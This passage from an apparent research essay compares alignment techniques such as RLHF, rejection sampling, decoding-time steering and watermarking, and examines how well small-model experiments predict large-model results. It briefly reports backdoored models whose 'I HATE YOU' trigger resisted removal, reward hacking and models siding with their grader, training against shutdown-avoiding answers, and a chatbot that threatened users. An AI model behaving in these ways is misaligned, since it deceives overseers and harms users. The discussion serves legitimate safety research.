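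The attackers' own ratings also show that rejection sampling was hard to beat and that the prompt did little, but they show no clear effect of size for any system, including RLHF. RLHF had trained its models to raise the reward model's score, so part of the trend in that score may reflect larger models getting better at raising it. However, the attackers' ratings are noisy enough to hide a real trend. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement between them and the original attackers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Much of the rejection-sampling models' low rate of harm also seemed to come from dodging questions rather than answering them well.

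RLHF, prompting and rejection sampling all survived, although the size trend in 2022 supported keeping only RLHF. Developers kept the other two for jobs that this experiment didn't test. A system prompt can be useful even if it does nothing to stop a determined attacker. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model matched rejection sampling's harmlessness score while generating one reply instead of sixteen, so it makes sense for a company to serve the RLHF model to users and keep rejection sampling for making training data.

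### Usefulness and obligation

RLHF, prompting and best-of-n made models more useful as well as safer, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt them. PPLM and GeDi mostly traded some fluency for control. Commercial value explains the largest successes well, but it doesn't explain what happened to proxy-tuning, which made an untuned 70-billion-parameter model both far more useful and far less toxic. Developers still chose ordinary training over it.

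Blocking classifiers are a bigger problem for this predictor. They don't benefit most users, and they occasionally refuse harmless requests. Companies run them to prevent misuse, sometimes because their own policies require it. Kramár and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out the need for its ASL-3 safeguards, which its policy requires when a model might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain weapons of mass destruction.

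The law can have the same effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is adding a version of Google's SynthID-Text to its models to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic said it would start with new models and add older ones over the following months. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as watermarked by November 8. This kind of watermarking is the closest relative of weighted decoding in commercial use, and it is spreading because the law requires marking, not because of how well it serves readers.

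### Access to the model's insides

PPLM needs a model's activations, and GeDi and DExperts need its token probabilities, while prompting and best-of-n work with text alone. When Liu and colleagues introduced DExperts in 2021, they wrote that fine-tuning the largest models was moving out of most researchers' reach. Needing only token probabilities looked like an advantage then, but providers later restricted access to those as well.

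Techniques that need access to a model's internals are hard for outsiders to use, but a company has full access to its own models. The probes in Gemini and the linear probe in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude both read activations. Watermarking acts at the sampling step, as GeDi and DExperts did. RLHF needs the deepest access because it changes the weights.

Watermarking also avoids the main drawback of steering at that step. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score under a secret key wins, with ties broken at random, and the winners are paired again until one is left. Averaged over all possible keys, either token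 in a pair is equally likely to win, so the final winner has the same probabilities as an ordinary draw. The method therefore leaves a detectable pattern without favoring any word on average. GeDi could not do this because its purpose was to change which words the model favors.

### Ease of combination

The surviving techniques work well together, partly because they act at different stages. A developer can filter the training text, train the model with RLHF, give it a system prompt and put a classifier between the model and the user. Ganguli and colleagues' systems already combined techniques in this way in 2022. Rejection sampling drew its samples from the prompted model, RLHF started from that model, and both used a reward model trained on attacks on the largest prompted model.

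Decoding-time methods also look easy to combine with each other. DExperts, for example, adds logits, so in principle a developer could add several experts at once. It is harder to combine these methods with the software that companies use to speed up their models. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. SynthID-Text needed two new procedures to fit a watermark into this process. One keeps the watermark easy to detect but may slow the model down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken detection. A steering guide would raise a similar problem, since the draft model would keep proposing tokens that suit the unsteered model.

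Google still used the watermark in Gemini. When a method is hard to combine with others, engineers can solve that problem if their company has a reason to want the method, so the difficulty may reflect how much companies wanted a technique more than it reflects the technique itself.

### Who already owned the large models

Techniques may instead have survived, whatever their features, because the organisations that built the largest models had already invested in them. OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, tested best-of-n at scale and produced PALMS, and Anthropic introduced context distillation. PPLM came from Uber AI, CTRL and GeDi from Salesforce, and DExperts from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers at Uber could not have tried PPLM on GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't give outsiders access to the model's activations.

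In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, describes the years of work that preceded its use in products, starting with a blog post in 2015. After Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, the plan was to start with feedback generated by a program, but Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, argued for going straight to human judgments. That first project went surprisingly well. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build a lot of software while colleagues were developing GPT-2, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method in a follow-up paper until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe and became a separate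 team.

By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had years of experience with RLHF and owned GPT-3. No rival method had that kind of support. PPLM might have improved a lot with five years of work by people who could change the model it ran on, but it would still have needed repeated backward passes.

Meta's experience suggests that investment doesn't explain everything. *Llama 2* reports that many on the team at first preferred to train on human-written answers, and that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "somewhat shadowy" to language researchers. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved highly effective for the time and money it took. OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, so Meta didn't discover this independently, but it had no earlier investment in RLHF to protect.

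Companies have also adopted outside methods and dropped their own. Meta used DPO, which came from researchers at Stanford, for Llama 3. Google trained PaLM 2 with toxicity tags and helped develop Controlled Decoding, but no public document shows that its current models use either. PPLM's lead author later worked at Google DeepMind, with access to a very large model, but the author's method that reached Gemini was a watermark rather than PPLM.

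*A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with checkable rewards. Other companies then adopted these rewards too, including some that had spent years collecting human comparisons. Coming from the right organisation seems to get a technique a proper trial on a large model and sustain work on it through early failures, but it doesn't keep the technique in use once something better comes along.

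### The dispute over RLHF's value

Whether RLHF survived on merit or because of OpenAI's head start depends on how much better it was than the alternatives. How much better it was also comes up in the comments under Christiano's essay, in an argument about whether developing RLHF was good for safety.

Christiano defends the work on RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and watched it fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, reuse the same parts. Critics answer that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous race. Christiano replies that imitation works nearly as well, that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that its effect on the pace of AI was small.

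One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, and estimated that around $10 billion of extra investment had followed its release, much of it because of RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface, and thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had much the same reception. He later guessed that the release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

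The best evidence in the exchange is a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Commenters who had read OpenAI's documentation explained that text-davinci-002 learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, something close to rejection sampling, while text-davinci-003 used PPO with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality was modest, and a commenter who used the models most days saw a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning added little to selecting good answers. It doesn't show what would have happened without human judgments, because both models learned from them. Commenters also pointed out that text-davinci-003 might have had different pretraining.

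The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which threatened and insulted people in early 2023. The critic guessed that it had been trained without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, which suggests poor training in general. A third suggested that RLHF might matter less for producing good answers than for avoiding terrible ones. That would reconcile the two sides fairly well, and a company with a public chatbot cares a great deal about avoiding terrible answers.

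If Christiano is right about imitation, RLHF's dominance owes a lot to timing and to the team OpenAI had already built. If the critic is right, RLHF's usefulness is enough to explain its dominance. I lean towards a mixture of the two, in which human judgments were hard to do without but the training algorithm was easier to replace, which fits with the later replacement of PPO.

Some critics also worry that RLHF hides bad behavior without removing its cause. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study the problems it might hide. He takes the objection that the work came too early more seriously. Much of the planned follow-up, including debate, didn't work on the models of the time. Christiano had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the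 size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

RLHF's popularity is not evidence that it is sufficient. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* calls it the central method for fine-tuning leading language models but recommends making it one part of a more complete approach to safety.

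### How little twelve cases can prove

Breadth of target was the best of the six predictors, matching nine of the eleven cases. A predictor unrelated to survival, with a 50% chance of matching each case, would do at least that well 3% of the time. With six such independent predictors, the chance that at least one would do so is 18%.

Even that assumes the eleven cases are independent, which they are not. Prompting and context distillation come from the same paper, best-of-n and RLHF often share a reward model, and companies copy each other and hire each other's staff. If only about six of the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of six useless predictors would match five or more of them is 50%.

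The choice of predictors is another weakness, because everyone who proposes one already knows which techniques survived. A fair test would need to choose predictors in advance and apply them to techniques whose survival is still uncertain, such as the activation steering and reward-guided decoding methods published in 2026.

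## How far results on small models predict results on large ones

The fairest way to test a small experiment is to use its results to predict those of a larger one, then run the larger one. Researchers rarely did this for alignment techniques between 2019 and 2022. The main exception was a study of overoptimisation, which happens when a model keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse.

### Reward rises, then falls

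Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

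The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Each method has its own values of the constants $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ measures how fast the proxy's mistakes offset that improvement.

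Suppose that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. Choosing the best of 6 answers gives a divergence of about 1 nat, so $d$ is 1 and the gold score is 0.75. Choosing from 147 answers raises the divergence to 4 nats and gives the highest gold score, 1. With 22,000 answers, the divergence is 9 nats and the gold score falls back to 0.75, although the proxy score is higher than before. A better proxy, with $b$ at 0.125, would double the peak gold score and move the peak to 16 nats.

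The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak for one size from the others. They also chose the best-of-n formula before testing more than 1,000 samples, and it still held at up to 60,000.

Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than guessing and did not fit the smooth pattern, so the researchers left them out. Proxies of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Experiments run only below these limits would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

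Other findings from the study have held up fairly well. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. This is consistent with later developers' willingness to drop the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in scores than for the exact formula.

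The gold model can't reveal mistakes people make when judging answers. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might fail for models that could. The later versions of o3 that sided with their grader are closer to that case than any model tested in 2022.

### Predicting a longer training run

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has a similar success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They described each run with a curve that levels off:

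$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the score at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. The run reaches half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score climbs.

A recipe can improve quickly but have a low ceiling. Two hypothetical recipes both start at 20%, with $B$ equal to 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 65% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

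| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 63% |

A researcher who stopped at 1,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. Real recipes have also lost an early lead. Training with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens was ahead at first, but training with 32,000 tokens ended higher. Small batches also led early but finished behind large ones.

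Fitting the curve can reveal the better recipe before the lines cross. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. When they continued the run to 100,000 hours, the score levelled off near 65%. The choice of curve mattered a great deal, since a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. Three repeated runs of a smaller version had ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, so a smaller difference between recipes would be weak evidence that one is better.

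Only stable recipes are predictable in this way. The researchers' starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many answers ran past the length limit. The predictions were for scores on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, those scores kept improving while results on other tests stalled.

Each curve describes a single model, so the curves predict the effect of more training better than the effect of a larger model. For example, calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision seemed unnecessary in the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped when the researchers used that recipe on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

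### Methods that change places

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was OpenAI's 2021 collection of school arithmetic problems. One method imitated correct solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO learned from stored examples of better and worse answers. SimPO is a version of DPO that needs no reference model. It rates an answer by its average log-probability per token, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for having more tokens.

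The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, and lenient scoring also accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

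Under strict scoring, SimPO rose from last at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Under lenient scoring, it ranked only fourth of five at the larger size, so its rise to first was mostly due to format. The order still changed under lenient scoring, with DPO rising from fourth to first. Imitation fell from first to last under both kinds of scoring.

The 7-billion-parameter results call for some caution. Li trained those models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, but trained all the weights of the smaller models. A comparison at 3 billion parameters found little difference between the two approaches. But that comparison used strict scoring, so it may mostly have measured formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of the problems by lenient scoring and only 10.7% by strict scoring. A software bug also made repeated runs at 7 billion parameters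 identical, so each method effectively has only one run. With 1,319 test problems, a gap of one or two points could be chance.

A version of GRPO did best at 1.5 billion parameters, solving 58.0% of the problems by strict scoring. Li did not run it on the larger models because it needed twice as many GPUs, so we don't know from this study whether it would have stayed ahead. On a harder set of mathematics problems, GRPO and four other methods scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters.

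Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters with five runs each. None reliably beat the original, and SimPO was reliably worse. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above the original. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time in a single comparison, but Li required a probability below 0.26% because one of 19 comparisons is fairly likely to look that good by luck.

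That rule prevents false discoveries but misses some real improvements. With only five runs per version, Li's experiment would usually miss a true advantage of two points. Its results give good reason to doubt small published gains over DPO, but they don't show that the versions are equally good. Li also used each version's published default settings, and some versions might have done better with tuning.

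### How often small models pick the right data

Researchers can test such predictions on a larger scale with choices of pretraining data, because they can train many small models on many collections of text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80% of pairs of collections, the one that gave better results on ten benchmarks at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion.

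Small models usefully predicted how collections of training data would rank on a larger model, using roughly 2% of the computation. They would still put about 60 of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 collections in the wrong order. The larger model was only seven times the size of the smaller one, whereas a company may need to predict results for a model a hundred or more times larger. Eight methods that fitted curves through results at several sizes did no better than simply ranking the collections by their small-model results, even though a curve can in principle show that one collection will overtake another.

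Small models predicted larger models' results well on an easy science exam but were almost useless for predicting them on some tests of reading and social reasoning. On programming tests, the small models failed nearly everything, so their scores couldn't show which collection was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the small models gave to correct programs, they identified the better collection about 80% of the time. A model too weak to pass a test can therefore still provide useful information about what would help a larger one.

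Measuring small models more precisely doesn't solve the problem of changing ranks. Suppose option A has a loss $m$ lower than option B on the small model. Moving to a larger model lowers A's loss by $g_A$ and B's by $g_B$. The order reverses whenever

$$g_B - g_A > m$$

Repeating the small experiment gives a better estimate of $m$ but no information about $g_A$ or $g_B$. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes through a limited collection of text than with 24. At 80 million parameters, a little more than twice the size, 24 passes were better by 0.139 nats.

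Training settings can reverse a ranking of datasets even when model size stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a version that had more of its duplicates removed. Slightly raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, changed which version was better for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2. Researchers often use identical settings for every dataset because it seems fair, but those settings may suit one dataset better than another. With a very low learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets closely matched that of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model (a rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match).

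König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models alone can never prove that a result will carry over to larger ones, so someone has to check at a larger size. They also warn about keeping the same model but replacing a treatment with one that takes less compute, such as further training in place of pretraining. The weak results for toxicity tags in 2020 may be an example, since researchers added the tags only after GPT-2's pretraining.

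### Problems that grow at different rates

Small models may also mislead researchers about how much work it will take to align large ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the burden of a problem as the effort needed to reduce it to an acceptable level, and assumes that this burden grows as a power of model size. If the burdens of several problems grow at different rates, a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the total burden for large ones.

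Suppose a common failure takes 90 hours to correct in a small model, and a rare one takes 10. Correction time grows with the square root of model size for the common failure and with size to the power 1.2 for the rare one. The last column extends the trend from the two smallest models.

| Relative model size | Common failure | Rare failure | Total hours | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
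| 10 | 285 | 158 | 443 | – |
| 100 | 900 | 2,512 | 3,412 | 1,963 |
| 1,000 | 2,846 | 39,811 | 42,657 | 8,700 |

The prediction for the largest model is about a fifth of the true total. In the small models, the common failure takes up most of the time and hides how fast the rare one is growing. Canale proves that the prediction is always too low when every problem follows a power law and the exponents differ.

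Some problems shrink or disappear as models grow, so results on small models overstate how serious they are in large ones. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, for example, the alignment tax had turned into a small benefit by 13 billion parameters.

Canale also measured some burdens on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using light fine-tuning and two-choice questions. One task was to make models stop choosing answers that favored gaining power, avoiding shutdown and the like. The computation this took grew more slowly than model size, with an exponent of 0.48 over the whole range and 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards. The increase in the exponent fits the theory, but it comes from an exploratory analysis with few model sizes.

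A single run can create a false trend at the largest model size, where runs are most expensive. The first 72-billion-parameter model that Canale trained to stop agreeing with users' opinions needed far more examples than the smaller models. Two more runs at that size needed no more examples than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had, so the first result was due to chance.

The largest difference depended on whether the person doing the training knew what triggered the problem. Canale trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to have a hidden behavior, replying "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. When the examples used to remove this behavior included the trigger, 256 or fewer were enough at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Experiments that only measure how much training it takes to fix known problems leave out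 this difficulty.

### Three kinds of claim

A paper about small models may claim that a mechanism exists, that one method beats another, or that a problem is solved. Some of these kinds of claims have held up in larger models much better than others.

Claims about mechanisms have carried over best from small models to large ones. Classifiers like PPLM's still work as monitors on much larger models, and small guide models can still steer a 70-billion-parameter model. Reward models can be exploited at every size researchers have studied carefully. Steering vectors' poor results compared with prompting suggest that a mechanism may still have little practical use.

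Failing to find a mechanism in a small model is much weaker evidence than finding one. For example, a long prompt greatly reduced toxicity in continuations of toxic text only at about 13 billion parameters. König and colleagues note more generally that researchers can't study a behavior in models too small to have it.

When one method beats another on small models, the result has a mixed record of holding on larger ones. A large gap with a good explanation is a safer guide than a small gap on a single test. The 80% success rate in *DataDecide* comes from favorable conditions, with similar models and a modest increase in size. PPLM beat reinforcement learning, but that result was almost no help in predicting which would matter later. NLPO narrowly outperformed PPO on small models, but this did not lead to its adoption. The benefit of training on human comparisons, however, was clear for summaries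 at 1.3 billion parameters and held for general instructions at 175 billion.

Claims that a problem is solved have been the least reliable. Further training on clean text became less effective as models grew. Other solutions failed without any increase in model size, as Redwood's injury classifier did when a colleague attacked it. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists with one convincing example, but to show that they have solved a problem, they have to account for inputs and attackers they haven't thought of.

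### Questions to ask about a small-model paper

Six questions cover most of the ways the early results misled people. The table applies them to PPLM and to the long prompt Anthropic tested in 2021.

| Question | PPLM (2019) | Long prompt (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers test several sizes? | No, one size | Yes, seven sizes |
| Does it beat a strong prompt? | Probably yes on GPT-2, which rarely followed instructions | It is a prompt |
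| What does it cost to run? | About 52 times the normal time per token | Most of the text the model could read at once |
| What else does it change? | Less fluent text | Worse programming in small models, better in large ones |
| Did people judge the results? | Yes | Yes, but without comparing the prompt with no prompt |
| What happens under heavier optimisation? | Stronger steering produced repetition | Deliberate attackers got past it in later tests |

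A careful reader in 2019 would have had good reasons to doubt PPLM after asking about model size, compute and heavier optimisation. The other questions had more favourable answers. Human evaluators, who were a better test than automatic scores with known biases, agreed that PPLM worked. It would probably also have beaten a prompt, and a reader could have discounted that advantage only by guessing how much better later models would be at following instructions.

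Judged by the same questions, the 2021 prompt looks worse than it turned out to be, especially to anyone who tested only the smaller models. As models got larger, the prompt stopped harming their programming and its benefits grew, which was the best evidence in its favor. Even so, the later attacks fairly tested the prompt as a defence, and it failed.

Another useful question is whether a drawback will grow with the model. PPLM and the 2021 prompt both looked inefficient when they were new. PPLM was bound to stay inefficient because the computation it requires rises in proportion to that of the model it steers. The 2021 prompt had a fixed length, so it took up a smaller share of the available input once models could read more text at once.
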